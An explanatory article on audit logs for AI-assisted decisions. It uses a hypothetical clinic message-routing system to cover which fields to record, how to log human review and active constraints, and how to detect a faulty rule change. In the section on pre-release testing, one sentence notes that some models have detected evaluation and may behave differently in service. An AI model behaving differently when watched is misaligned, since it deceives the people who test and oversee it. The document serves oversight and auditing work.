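# Audit logs as a safety control for AI-assisted decisions: what to record, how to review it and how to detect regressions

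## What audit telemetry is and what kind of control it is

Audit telemetry consists of records that a system produces automatically as it runs and that an organisation keeps so that people can later reconstruct the system's decisions and check them against a standard. Banks have long kept such records for payments, and hospitals for access to patients' files. The newer use is to record decisions that involve an AI model, such as which patient messages are urgent, which loan applications go to a human officer and which requests a model may answer.

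A decision record is the log entry, or linked set of entries, for a single decision of this kind. Someone who opens it months later should be able to work out what the system did and why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a principle called auditability, under which authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an autonomous AI agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a broader audit trail that also includes the approvals, waivers and sign-offs behind a system, which come from people rather than from the running program.

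### An example: routing messages at a clinic

In a hypothetical example, a clinic group receives 10,000 patient messages a day. A language model, working under fixed rules, reads each message and proposes one of four routes.

| Route | Share of messages | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Routine draft reply | 70% | 7,000 |
| Same-day nurse | 20% | 2,000 |
| Urgent clinician | 6% | 600 |
| Person only | 4% | 400 |

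The model drafts an answer on the routine route but not on the "person only" route, where a member of staff deals with the message from the start. Staff can override any route, that is, decide differently from what the system proposed. The figures count routes after the rules have applied and before any overrides.

One of the rules, C7, sends every message that mentions chest symptoms to the urgent clinician, whatever the model would have chosen. C7 is an example of a constraint, which is any rule, threshold, filter, instruction or permission that limits what the system may decide or do. On a normal day, 200 of the 600 messages sent to urgent clinicians trigger C7.

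### Dashboards, tests and documents

The clinic's technicians can already see whether the service is up, how many seconds the model needs for a message and what each day costs. This is performance monitoring, and it doesn't show whether the decisions are good. All 7,000 routine drafts could appear within two seconds on a day when some of those patients needed a doctor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, between conventional telemetry, which shows engineers what resources a program used, and the information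 an auditor needs about why the program took an action and whether the policy allowed it.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues against marking some debugging logs "for compliance" and treating them as sufficient audit records, which it describes as the dominant practice. Developers read debugging logs during an incident with the whole system at hand, but an auditor or regulator may have to establish what happened, and on whose authority, long afterwards and with access to only part of the system. The paper therefore calls for a fixed structure, completeness that does not depend on each programmer remembering to write an entry, and tamper-evidence, meaning that people can notice later changes to the record. Its hardest requirement is that an investigator can still reconstruct events when some of the information is missing.

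In a small test, *Brain API* (2026) compares the log of an admission checker with a fuller record of the decision. An admission checker is a program that receives one proposed request, admits or rejects it, and writes an entry. The test considers whether an auditor with only the record could answer six questions: whether the system admitted the request, which capability served it, what else the system considered, why it rejected each alternative, whether a permissible alternative existed, and whether the decision holds up when someone derives it again. An auditor could answer all six from the fuller record, but the ordinary log showed only whether the system admitted the request and why it rejected what it rejected. The people who designed the fuller record also chose the questions, so the six-to-two result should not be taken as a measure of logs in general. The gap arises because an entry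 with one proposal and one verdict has no place for the alternatives.

Testing before release is no substitute for audit telemetry. Rao and colleagues give several reasons. Testers work in controlled environments that lack the variety of real use. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in service. Another reason matters at least as much for the clinic. A test covers only the version tested, and somebody will change the system afterwards.

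A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, evaluation results and limits. Ojewale and colleagues call documents of this kind "curated and static" because someone compiles them, often by hand, to describe a model at a particular release. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for evidence about individual AI decisions, also distinguishes a model's characteristics from events at runtime. In a hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues' paper, a bank's customer follows a chatbot's advice on a mortgage, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the model was serving that channel at the time, which prompt templates were active, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix and with whose permission. No model card could contain these details, however carefully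 it was written. According to the paper, many organisations would have to piece them together from configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

To accountants and auditors, a control is any measure an organisation takes to keep a risk within bounds. They classify controls by when they act, and a bank card illustrates the three usual kinds. The PIN is a preventive control because it stops a thief before any money leaves the account. The monthly statement is a detective control because it lets the owner discover a withdrawal that has already happened. Cancelling the card and refunding the money are corrective controls, which limit or repair the damage once someone has found it.

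Audit telemetry, like the monthly statement, is a detective control. Packt's *Control categories*, part of an exam guide for IT risk managers, gives audit logs as a standard example of this type, alongside network intrusion detection systems. In the clinic, C7 is a preventive control because it acts before a message reaches the wrong queue. The log is a detective control, while repairing a faulty rule and phoning the affected patients would be corrective.

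Guidance differs slightly on whether correction is part of a detective control. The University of Exeter's *Risk Control Types Guidance* lists corrective controls separately and notes that a detective control needs to be followed by one. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has only two categories. It treats correction as part of the detective control, whose effectiveness depends on how promptly the problem is corrected. Under either definition, a log controls nothing if nobody reads it, and under GAO's it also falls short if the reader can't act on it.

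GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls before detective ones, because preventive controls generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources and work well against fraud and improper payments. Where managers cannot put a preventive control in place, GAO advises them to strengthen their detective controls and speed them up. GAO was writing about public money, which an agency can sometimes recover. The case for prevention is, if anything, stronger in a clinic, because a clinic cannot give back the hours that a patient with a heart attack spent waiting.

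Detection can also prevent wrongdoing. GAO observes that a higher chance of being caught may deter fraud, and a nurse who knows that the clinic logs every access may well hesitate to open a neighbour's file. This deters only people who know they are doing wrong, so it does not prevent a mistake in a rule that everyone believes to be correct.

A writer on the blog of ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, argues that proof of what an AI system did comes after the fact, so an organisation that can reconstruct a bad decision may still have had no way to interrupt it. The post is opinion rather than research, but its distinction between evidence and intervention agrees with the older distinction between detective and preventive controls.

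### Monitoring and auditing

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses "monitoring" for reading a system's records while the system works and "auditing" for reading them long afterwards. It treats the AI system as a black box that receives an input and produces an output at each step. An assessment property is a function *f* that takes the sequence of input-output pairs so far (*p*₁, *p*₂, and so on) and returns a value. The value may be a number or one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or neither yet.

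A monitor is a program that computes *f*. It runs continuously during operation and can report a violation as soon as one occurs. A log auditor receives a sequence of *n* pairs from the past and returns the whole series of verdicts:

*f′*(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*) = ( *f*(*p*₁), *f*(*p*₁, *p*₂), …, *f*(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*) )

Take the property that every message mentioning chest symptoms goes to the urgent clinician, and suppose that three messages arrive. A request for a repeat prescription takes the routine route. A complaint of a tight chest goes to the urgent clinician. A third patient reports chest pain since breakfast and gets a routine draft. A monitor returns "neither yet" after the first message, "neither yet" after the second and "violated" after the third, at the moment when the wrong route appears. A log auditor that receives the three entries a month later returns exactly the same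 verdicts, as a list. (It could never return "satisfied" for this property, because the next message might always break the rule.)

So the test is the same, and only the timing differs. Alamdari and colleagues observe that anyone with a monitor can build a log auditor by calling the monitor on the first entry, then on the first two, and so on to the end of the log. In the basic version, once a property is violated, it stays violated. A clinic that wants to know how many messages went astray each day would need their variant that resets after each violation and continues.

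Before a program can apply the rule, something has to label each message as mentioning chest symptoms or not, and the proof that the method's verdicts are sound assumes that this labelling is perfect. If the clinic's programmers built the labeller from C7's own list of wordings, the check would miss every message that C7 misses, and the monitor would report no problems.

Other sources use "monitoring" more loosely. Rao and colleagues apply it to any type of measurement after deployment, which would include a search through last year's log. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a joint body of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, instead distinguishes ongoing monitoring from separate evaluations. It recommends both because a gradual loss of accuracy can be hard to see from day to day, while a periodic review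 of historical cases gives a fresh view of it.

A plain monitor and a log auditor are both detective controls, meaning that they detect faults without changing what the system does. They differ in detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and when someone responsible knows of it. The delay may be minutes with a monitor, if somebody is there to receive the alarm, and may be three months with a quarterly audit. An intervening monitor would be a preventive control. Alamdari and colleagues use this term for a program that alters an input or replaces an output before a predicted violation happens, for instance by handing the step to a safer model.

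### The fault in rule C7

C7 recognises chest symptoms by a list of phrases that the clinic's staff revise from time to time. Version 14 of the rule accidentally omits some of the old phrases, so 60 of the 200 daily messages about chest symptoms no longer trigger it. The model assigns these 60 a routine draft reply, and C7 no longer overrides that choice. The rule now triggers 140 times a day. The number of messages sent to the urgent clinicians each day falls from 600 to 540, and the number sent to the routine route rises from 7,000 to 7,060.

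C7 is still in force, every message still gets a route, and replies come as quickly as before, so nothing appears broken. Many of the 60 patients will turn out to have heartburn or a strained muscle, and a member of staff who reads one of the messages closely may override the route. But some patients will have a serious condition and nobody will correct their route. After a week, the system has misrouted 420 messages. COSO asks organisations to keep a version history, an approval procedure and a plan for reversing changes, even for prompts and thresholds. The edit to the list of wordings looks just as minor, but it has disabled almost a third of a safety rule.

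Suppose a patient messages her clinic about pressure behind her breastbone, receives a routine reply, and goes to hospital the next day. She complains, and the clinic appoints an investigator. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a similar inquiry into a note-writing assistant at a health system where follow-up of abnormal test results came late. Their reviewers want to know which version and settings were active, how these had changed, how often clinicians accepted the assistant's suggestions with few edits, and which approvals supported its wider use. In the patient's case, the investigator would ask roughly the following questions.

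1. What did the patient write, and which route did the system propose?
2. Which version of C7 was in force when the message arrived, and did the message trigger it?
3. Did the model choose the routine route by itself, or did some other rule or a second model send the message there?
4. Did anyone on the staff see the message in time to override the route?
5. Would the outcome have been different under version 13?
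6. Who changed the rule, when, with whose approval and after what tests?
7. Which other patients' messages went the same way, and since what date?
8. Can the investigator trust that the log is complete and that nobody has altered it?
9. How early could the clinic have noticed?

An investigator would naturally begin with the complaint and work down the list. But the seventh question is the urgent one for the other patients, because some of them may still be waiting for a clinician, and the rule affects another 60 messages every day until someone repairs it.

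## What the record of one decision must contain

The clinic can also use the investigator's questions to design its records. For each question, it works out which fact would answer it and makes that fact a field, instead of keeping whatever the software happens to write. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes testing a record that answers every question by deleting one answer and checking what a reader can no longer do. If the reader can still do everything, the record doesn't need that answer.

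According to Brandes, a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the result, see how far anyone may rely on it, derive it again (or see why nobody can), and challenge it. He argues from these four uses that the record should answer ten questions. Most resemble the investigator's, such as what material the decision rested on, who or what decided, and under which rule. An investigator might not think to ask what the result does *not* establish. At the clinic, "routine" means only that neither the model nor a rule picked the message out. A nurse could later misread it as meaning that a clinician read the message and wasn't worried, so it would help to store a one-line definition beside the label. Brandes wrote the ten questions with his own earlier record format in mind and did not test them on readers, so only his argument supports them.

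### The fields and the questions they answer

Each record must contain an identifier for the decision and another for the patient's message, along with the times when the message arrived, the system proposed a route and the reply went out. The investigator needs the identifiers to connect the complaint with the decision, and the times to tell which version of C7 was in force and whether anyone on the staff saw the message before the patient went to hospital. The record should also show when the system created it. Brandes argues that this should be at the moment of the decision, because a reader cannot tell an accurate later account from a rationalisation.

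The input is everything that reached the model, meaning the message and anything the software retrieved to go with it, such as a medication list or the note from the last visit. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for AI in clinical coordination, keeps pointers to the patient's health records together with a time stamp and a hash of the context. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if the text is altered. The time stamp is needed because a medication list may have changed by the time somebody investigates. Without the input, nobody can check what the patient wrote or run her message through version 13 of C7 to see whether the outcome would have been different. The clinic also couldn't search for the other patients, since only the wording of their messages distinguishes them from thousands of people with harmless requests.

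The record must also identify the model, the prompt template and the settings. A model's name may not be enough to identify it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, has one field for the model that a program requested and another for the model that answered, which in its example is a particular dated release. If the clinic's supplier had replaced the model in the same week as the edit to C7, an investigator without these fields could not separate the effects of the two changes. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, classes the lack of a usable link between logs and the system's version as a gap.

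The output is the route and draft that the model produced, before any rule or person changed them. Keeping only the final route would have concealed how much the clinic depended on C7. Under version 13, the model produced routine drafts for the 60 daily messages that version 14 misses, and only C7 stopped them. Because those messages then went to the urgent clinician, a log of final routes would have shown 60 sound decisions. Without the output field, the investigator can't say whether the model chose the routine route by itself.

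A log can record a machine-learning model's input, output and stated confidence, but not how the model got from the input to the output (Solozobov, 2026, *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*). If the model adds a sentence of justification, the clinic should file it as more output, not as an explanation.

The record must contain the final action as well as the proposed route. The final action is what the clinic did, for example sending a particular text to the patient at 09:40 or phoning her. Without this entry, the clinic could list the misrouted patients but not tell which of them are still waiting for a clinician.

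The later outcome may be a hospital admission, a complaint, a second message or nothing. It is the only field that can show whether a misrouted patient came to harm, and it arrives days or weeks after the rest. Nobody should alter the original record, even to add the outcome, so Solozobov's solution is to seal it and put later facts in new records that refer to its identifier.

Every record must also include the constraints in force and the path the case took, each in its own block. The next two sections cover these blocks.

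### Changes, approvals and waivers

For a change to C7, the decision record needs only a version number that leads to a separate entry showing who made the change, who approved it and what tests were run first. One edit affected 60 messages a day, so copying its history into every record would be wasteful and would make inconsistencies more likely.

Ojewale and colleagues describe an audit trail that could hold such entries. It covers a system from its training data and the choice of a base model through adaptation, evaluation and deployment to daily operation and incidents. Every entry includes an identifier, a time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment concerned. Software writes most of the entries, but people write three kinds: approvals, which allow something, such as a wider release; risk waivers, which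 permit a departure from a standard control within a stated period or scope; and attestations, in which somebody vouches for something, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each of these includes an owner, a reason and any conditions.

Because these entries are in the same sequence as the technical ones, a reader can see whether a deployment came before or after its approval. In the mortgage case, the bank's investigators could retrieve every event around the date of the complaint instead of searching through emails, and rollout entries would show which customers had access to the chatbot. In the hospital case, the safety team could see whether clinicians had to review the assistant's drafts and when a monitoring job last checked the notes for completeness.

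The accompanying software is a small demonstration, so this framework has not been tested in the field. Ojewale and colleagues also say that a trail gives the order of events but not their causes, so the bank would still have to interview its staff. For C7, an entry such as "wording list updated, existing tests passed, approved by the clinical lead" would identify the people and the date, but it would show the missing phrases only if it also linked to the old and new lists.

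### What the Brain API test adds

The six-to-two result in *Brain API* comes closest to measuring how useful the extra fields are. It comes from only ten decisions, each between a permitted and a forbidden configuration from a public library of rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The paper's author, Alexander Chernov, acknowledges that the evaluation is small.

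The sixth question was whether an auditor could derive the decision again from the record alone. For all ten decisions, an auditor could do so by taking the highest-ranked candidate that had passed the policy check. This check is useful, but it shows only that the record is internally consistent. The ranking and the policy verdicts come from the same record, so an auditor relying on a wrong verdict would reach the same wrong choice as the system.

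The prototype's record was also far from complete. The paper lists seven things such a record should contain. The prototype recorded three fully (the candidates, the rejected alternatives with reasons, and the rationale), recorded three in part, and left out the context at the time of the decision. It still scored six out of six because none of the six questions depended on that context. A record like this would have scored lower if an investigator had asked what the patient wrote or what her medication list contained that morning.

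The clinic can directly borrow the idea of recording a score for each option. Its four routes are fixed, so everyone knows the alternatives, but the scores would show whether "routine" scored slightly or much higher than "urgent".

### Recording the human step

Most of the fields so far describe software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures happen between people and the system. Logs usually hold inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, versions and errors, which the paper says is not enough to show how people and software shared the work. It calls this shortfall the "interaction-trace gap". Its proposed schema records when authority passes between parties, the system's declared and actual roles, where people exercised oversight, how they repaired errors, and who owned the final decision.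 The paper illustrates the schema with a synthetic hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot.

Officially, the model at the clinic drafts replies and a member of staff decides whether to send them. If staff send nearly every draft unchanged within seconds, the model is in practice writing the clinic's replies. An investigator will also want to know who decided that receptionists, as well as nurses, could approve drafts. Repairs are the easiest part of the record to lose. A nurse who notices a worrying message among the routine ones may phone the patient. The patient is safe, but the log still shows a routine reply, and nobody learns that C7 has a gap.

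To capture the human step, the clinic could record the following:

- what the screen displayed, and whether that included the patient's message or only the draft;
- who was looking at it, in what role, and from what time;
- whether this person accepted the draft, edited it or overrode the route;
- the text and route before and after any change;
- the time between display and action;
- the reason for any edit or override.

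Published designs cover much of this list. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes a separate entry for every human edit, with a named reviewer and a reason for each intervention. When a person overrides the system, Solozobov's format requires the original output, the replacement, the time, and the person's pseudonym and reason. It also has an optional field for the delay.

When nobody overrides the system, Solozobov's format requires only an entry saying so. A record could therefore look the same whether a nurse read the message carefully and agreed with the route or never opened it at all. The investigator needs to know which of these happened to the message from the woman with pressure behind her breastbone, so the clinic should record acceptances as fully as overrides.

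Even the reviewer's identity can be hard to obtain. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a deployment in which the new logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual who checked a result. Recording the individual would have meant changing both the login system and the logging, and might have conflicted with staff privacy.

Even with all these fields, the clinic's log can't show whether a receptionist paid attention to a draft or agreed with it. It shows that the text was on the screen and that somebody pressed a button. Suppose a receptionist opened the patient's message and the draft at 09:40:02 and sent the draft unchanged at 09:40:11. Nine seconds is very little time to read both, but a quick reader might manage it if they were short. A gap of five minutes wouldn't prove that the receptionist had read them, because the receptionist could have been on the telephone.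 If the log also records a reason chosen from a menu, the receptionist may have just picked the first option.

The review times are more informative in aggregate. At nine seconds each, one person would get through 400 drafts in an hour, and it's hard to believe that anyone could read that many medical messages carefully. The clinic's 7,000 daily drafts would take 17.5 hours of staff time at that speed and almost 117 hours at a minute each. If the clinic pays for 20 hours, its managers can predict that reviews will be too quick without opening any records. But once staff know that managers watch the times, some will leave drafts open for longer without reading them any better.

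A log may fulfil a legal duty to record events and still be poor evidence of oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) raises this possibility about the EU's AI Act.

### Fields that are full but empty of meaning

A program can check whether a record has all its fields, but passing that check guarantees little. Brandes tested a schema (a formal description of a record's structure) on 164 deliberately damaged copies of three synthetic records. The schema check rejected every copy that lacked a required section but accepted all 113 with other defects. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank. Brandes designed both the damage and the schema, so the proportions can't be generalized, but the blank record shows that a record can pass the check without being useful.

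Stricter checks can reject blank fields but not stock phrases. Brandes also examined 25 explanations that online platforms had filed in a public EU database after restricting content or accounts. The database has a field for why the content broke the rule, but in 18 of the 25, no free text gave a reason specific to the item. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A language model graded the explanations and Brandes checked its grades, so another reader might count a few differently. The clinic should expect stock phrases in its own override reasons too, and "clinical judgement" will probably become the most common.

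A false record is harder to catch than an empty one. In another of the synthetic records, Brandes rewrote a divided vote as a unanimous one, and the false version passed every check. A digital signature would not have helped, because, as Kainan and Hershman note, it shows who produced a record and not whether its contents are true or complete. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records.

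A second record that the same person doesn't write can expose a false one. If a nurse notes in the decision record that she checked the patient's history before accepting a draft, the health-record system's access log should show that she opened the file. Telephone system records can likewise confirm that somebody made a call.

An accurate record of a bad decision is valuable because a reader can use it to find the error. Brandes constructed an example in which a program applied a rule to a case the rule didn't cover. No automatic check flagged the decision, but a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would get a different result.

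### Full text or pointers, every case or a sample

Copying the full text of 10,000 medical messages a day into the audit trail creates a second place from which they can leak. Ojewale and colleagues prefer to keep hashes and redacted summaries in the audit trail, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. Solozobov also recommends hashes for personal data.

A hash can confirm that a message somebody produces later is the original, but nobody can recover a lost message from it or search it for a phrase such as "tight chest". For the clinic, the sensible arrangement is to leave the message in the health-record system and put a pointer and a hash in the decision record. The pointer is useful only while the message exists, so the message and the decision record need the same retention period. Material that changes, such as a medication list, needs a saved copy or a pointer to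 a fixed version, so that an investigator sees the list as it was when the decision was made.

The other way to save space is to log less about most cases. Solozobov proposes three levels of detail and estimates, without measurements, that a minimal record takes 200 to 500 bytes and a full one 5 to 20 kilobytes. The clinic has no real reason to log less, because even at 20 kilobytes each, its full records come to 200 megabytes a day, or about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. A payment network that made 10,000 decisions a second would have a reason, since it would produce 200 megabytes every second.

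Sampling would also discard many of the records the clinic needs most urgently. If the clinic kept a random tenth of its records, it would have only about 6 of the 60 messages misrouted each day. That might be enough for a reviewer to notice the fault, but the clinic would have no record of how it handled the other 54 patients.

Choosing cases by risk is worse for this fault. In Solozobov's scheme, ordinary decisions get the minimal record, which omits the inputs, while cases that the system flags as risky or uncertain get fuller records. The 60 messages went wrong because the system treated them as routine, so they would get the minimal record unless the system flagged them as uncertain. Solozobov does advise at least the middle level for every decision of a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and *ComplianceAtlas* treats logging only a sample as a gap. A clinic can safely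 use sampling to choose which records people will read, provided that it has kept them all.

### A skeleton record

The record for the woman with pressure behind her breastbone might look like this, with invented details.

| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity and time | Decision D-48213 on message M-77120; message received 4 March 2026, 09:12:07; route proposed and record created 09:12:09 |
| Input | Pointer to the message, with hash; saved copy of the medication list as of 09:12 |
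| Model and prompt | Model requested; dated release that answered; prompt template 31; settings |
| Output | Proposed route: routine draft reply; scores for all four routes; text of the draft |
| Constraints | *To be filled in* |
| Routing | *To be filled in* |
| Human step | Message and draft displayed to receptionist S-114 at 09:40:02; accepted unchanged at 09:40:11; no override; no reason given |
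| Final action | Draft sent to the patient at 09:40:11 |
| Later outcome | Linked record of 9 March: complaint received; patient went to hospital on 5 March |

Anyone who read the record in this state would probably blame the receptionist, who had the message on the screen and sent the reply nine seconds later. The completed blocks don't show that the clinic had a rule for messages like this one, or that someone had recently edited the rule.

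## Recording which constraints were in force

The clinic needs a list of everything that limits its system before it can fill in the constraint block. Coded rules such as C7 are easy to list because somebody wrote each one as a separate item. Other constraints are in a prompt, on a settings page or inside a supplier's product, where people may not think of them as rules.

| Kind of constraint | Example at the clinic |
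|---|---|
| Written instruction | A line in prompt template 31 tells the model never to suggest a change of dose |
| Coded rule | C7 sends messages about chest symptoms to the urgent clinician |
| Confidence threshold | C9 sends a message to the same-day nurse if the model's score for "routine" is below 0.80 |
| Input or output filter | C11 holds back a draft that names a drug missing from the patient's medication list |
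| Tool permission | C12 lets the model read the medication list but not change it |
| Limit of scope | C3 puts messages about children under 16 on the "person only" route |

A program can record some constraints much better than others. For a coded rule, it can log whether the rule matched a message. For a threshold, it can log the value and the limit, which anyone can compare later. For an instruction in a prompt, it can log only the text, which doesn't show whether the model followed it.

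### Active, triggered and decisive constraints

A constraint is active if it was in force when the system made the decision, even if it was irrelevant to the case, as C7 is to a request for a repeat prescription. A constraint is triggered if the case met its condition. Normally, 200 messages a day trigger C7. A constraint is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it. If the model itself proposes the urgent clinician for a message about crushing chest pain, C7 is triggered but not decisive, because the patient would have reached the same queue without it.

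Many systems log only the rules that triggered. For the 60 misrouted messages, such a log would contain no record of C7, so an investigator from outside the clinic might never learn that the clinic had a rule about chest symptoms.

"Active constraint" has a different meaning in mathematical optimisation, where a constraint *g*(*x*) ≤ 0 is active at a solution *x* if *g*(*x*) = 0, so that the solution lies exactly on the limit. If a shopper has a budget of $50, that constraint is active if they spend $50 and inactive if they spend $30, although the budget applies in both cases. An engineer used to that meaning might log only the limits that a case reached, so the clinic should include its own definition in the description of the record.

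### How to log them

1. Give every constraint an identifier and a version, including lists of phrases.
2. Put all of them in one configuration bundle, together with the order of precedence and the default outcome when no rule triggers.
3. Compute a hash of the bundle.
4. In each decision record, write the hash, the rules that the program evaluated, the result of each with the values compared, and the order of precedence.
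5. Keep every bundle for as long as any record refers to it.

The default in the second step is easy to forget. When Chernov tested the *Brain API* prototype on example policies for Cedar, a language for access rules, it treated anything not forbidden as allowed, which would have inverted all the authorisation policies. Someone who has all the rules but the wrong default can therefore reconstruct the opposite of what happened.

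For the third step, the hash should change when the content changes and stay the same when only the layout does. Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that evaluates written rules on behalf of other software. When it hashes structured files for a signed bundle, it first puts their fields in alphabetical order, as Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* explains, so extra spaces make no difference. (Linking the hashes of successive records into a chain is a separate technique, which protects the log itself.)

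The program that applies the rules should compute the hash from the files it has loaded, because the clinic's repository may hold a newer version that never reached the running system. For example, if a signed bundle fails verification, Open Policy Agent reports the failure and keeps using the old bundle. The clinic could approve a version 15 that repairs C7 and still be running version 14.

The hash of a bundle, like the hash of a message, is useful only while the original exists. Keeping the bundles takes little storage, because the clinic needs only one copy of each, however many records refer to it. Settings held by a supplier may be harder to keep. Amazon Web Services lets customers of its filtering service delete old versions of their filters (*Deploy your guardrail*), so the clinic would need to export a version's settings before deleting it. The clinic also needs to know how to read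 the old files. Open Policy Agent's rule language has changed its syntax, and if a bundle doesn't specify which syntax it uses, the program's start-up settings determine how it reads the rules.

### Finding the decisive constraint

A program can find the decisive constraint by evaluating the case again with one rule removed. Let *x* be the message and its context, *m* the model's stored output and *R* the set of active constraints. A triggered constraint *c* is decisive if

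route(*x*, *m*, *R*) ≠ route(*x*, *m*, *R* without *c*)

Suppose a mother writes that her 12-year-old has had a sore chest since yesterday. The message triggers rules C7 and C3. C7 takes precedence, so the message goes to the urgent clinician. If the program removes C3, the route stays the same, but if it removes C7, the message takes the "person only" route, so C7 was decisive. C3 would have been decisive if the order of precedence were reversed, which is why the record needs to include the order. The test takes a fraction of a second because it uses the model's stored output and tries only the rules that were triggered.

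The method fails when either of two rules would have been enough on its own. Suppose another rule, C8, sends messages about breathlessness to the urgent clinician, and a patient reports a tight chest and trouble breathing. If either C7 or C8 is removed, the other still catches the message, so neither is decisive. Yet the patient might get a routine draft if both were missing. The program should therefore remove combinations of rules too. With *k* triggered rules there are 2*ᵏ* − 1 combinations to try, or 31 for five rules, which is still quick.

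Prompt instructions and input filters are harder to test. They change what the model receives, so the clinic can't rely on the stored output and has to run the model again. The output can vary between runs, so the clinic might compare 20 runs with the instruction and 20 without. That would show how much the instruction usually matters, but it couldn't prove that the instruction decided this case.

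### What happened when rules overruled a model

In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) ran something close to the removal test on 600 cases. Their design packages a written policy as a versioned unit that also specifies, among other things, what evidence a decision needs, when a person must review it, what to log and what to do if evidence is missing. They compared thirteen methods, and those that used a language model all used the same Gemma 4 model. There were four tasks with 150 cases each: answering questions about a policy, checking compliance, classifying risk and spotting conflicts between policies.

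The system gave the reference answer in 53.8% of cases when the audit record was on and the model's decisions were left unchanged. The best conventional method, which gave a model the relevant policy passages, did so in 49.8%. Accuracy rose to 61.2% when the system also had a controller, a set of fixed rules that could replace the model's decision.

That gain hides many new errors. The controller changed 401 decisions, of which 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong and 83 from one wrong answer to another. Its large gain came from the conflict tasks, where it scored 100%. The reference answer on those tasks was always "needs review", so a rule that escalated everything would have scored the same. On the other 450 tasks, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. The clearest loss was in risk classification, where accuracy fell from 70.7% to 47.3%. Of the four task types, risk classification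 is the closest to the clinic's work.

The exact figures probably won't carry over to other systems. The eleven policies were short research samples, one expert wrote the reference answers, and the researchers had used earlier results on the same tasks while developing the controller. But the experiment shows why "decisive" should never be read as "correct", since more than half of the controller's 401 interventions did not catch an error.

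Audit completeness was 100% both with and without the controller. It measures whether a method produces the fields needed to reconstruct a decision. This design always produces them, so Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report completeness separately from accuracy.

### What two existing formats record

The clinic can base its format on existing ones. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the entries the program can send to a server after each decision. AWS's *apply_guardrail* describes the response from Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial service that checks text entering or leaving a model.

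| What the clinic needs | Open Policy Agent | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Version in force | Revision label of the bundle | Identifier and version of the guardrail, and whether the request, the account or the organisation imposed it |
| Rules that triggered | Identifiers or labels of successfully evaluated rules, if their authors added any | A "detected" value for each filter |
| Values compared | The input, from which someone can recompute them | Confidence and filter strength, or score and threshold |
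| Effect | The result returned to the program that asked | The action of each filter and of the whole guardrail |
| Share of the text checked | No field | Characters checked, and characters in total |

Neither format has a field for the decisive constraint, but a reader can sometimes work it out from AWS's response. If exactly one filter blocked the text, that filter was decisive, and if two did, neither was decisive by itself.

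Neither format reliably records rules that were active but didn't trigger. Open Policy Agent lists only rules that it "successfully evaluated", which appears to leave out a rule whose condition the message didn't meet. If C7 were missing from the list, a reader would have to open the bundle to learn whether someone had deleted the rule or it hadn't matched. AWS offers a fuller output that includes filters that detected nothing, except for word filters and some pattern-matching filters. If the clinic had built C7, which is a list of phrases, as a word filter, the response for the woman with pressure behind her breastbone would not have listed it.

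Open Policy Agent's log can also omit information. If an organisation removes a password or a name before sending an entry, the entry lists the removed fields, so a reader knows that something is missing. But administrators can write rules that drop whole decisions, or set a rate limit above which the program drops entries. Dropping every decision in which no rule triggered would discard all 60 misrouted messages. When an entry is too large, the program leaves out the stored answers from outside services, which someone would need to repeat the decision exactly.

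### Declared and enforced constraints

A log entry that reads "C7: in force" may just be a line copied from a settings file, in which case it would look the same on a day when the rule never ran. Similarly, a test environment declared to be offline may have a working internet connection.

OPA Gatekeeper applies Open Policy Agent's rules to Kubernetes. Its documentation page *Handling Constraint Violations* shows a constraint in dry-run mode, in which the software reports violations without blocking them. The constraint's status includes the line "enforced: true" directly above two violations that Gatekeeper did not block. The line presumably means that Gatekeeper has loaded the constraint and is evaluating it, but an auditor could easily take it to mean that Gatekeeper was blocking violations.

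A constraint can also go unenforced during a fault. If Gatekeeper's checking service is down, its default setting lets requests through unchecked, according to OPA Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior*, although the constraint remains on the list. OPA Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes relying on a later audit to find whatever got in meanwhile. That audit can only examine objects that still exist, so it can't find a forbidden deletion.

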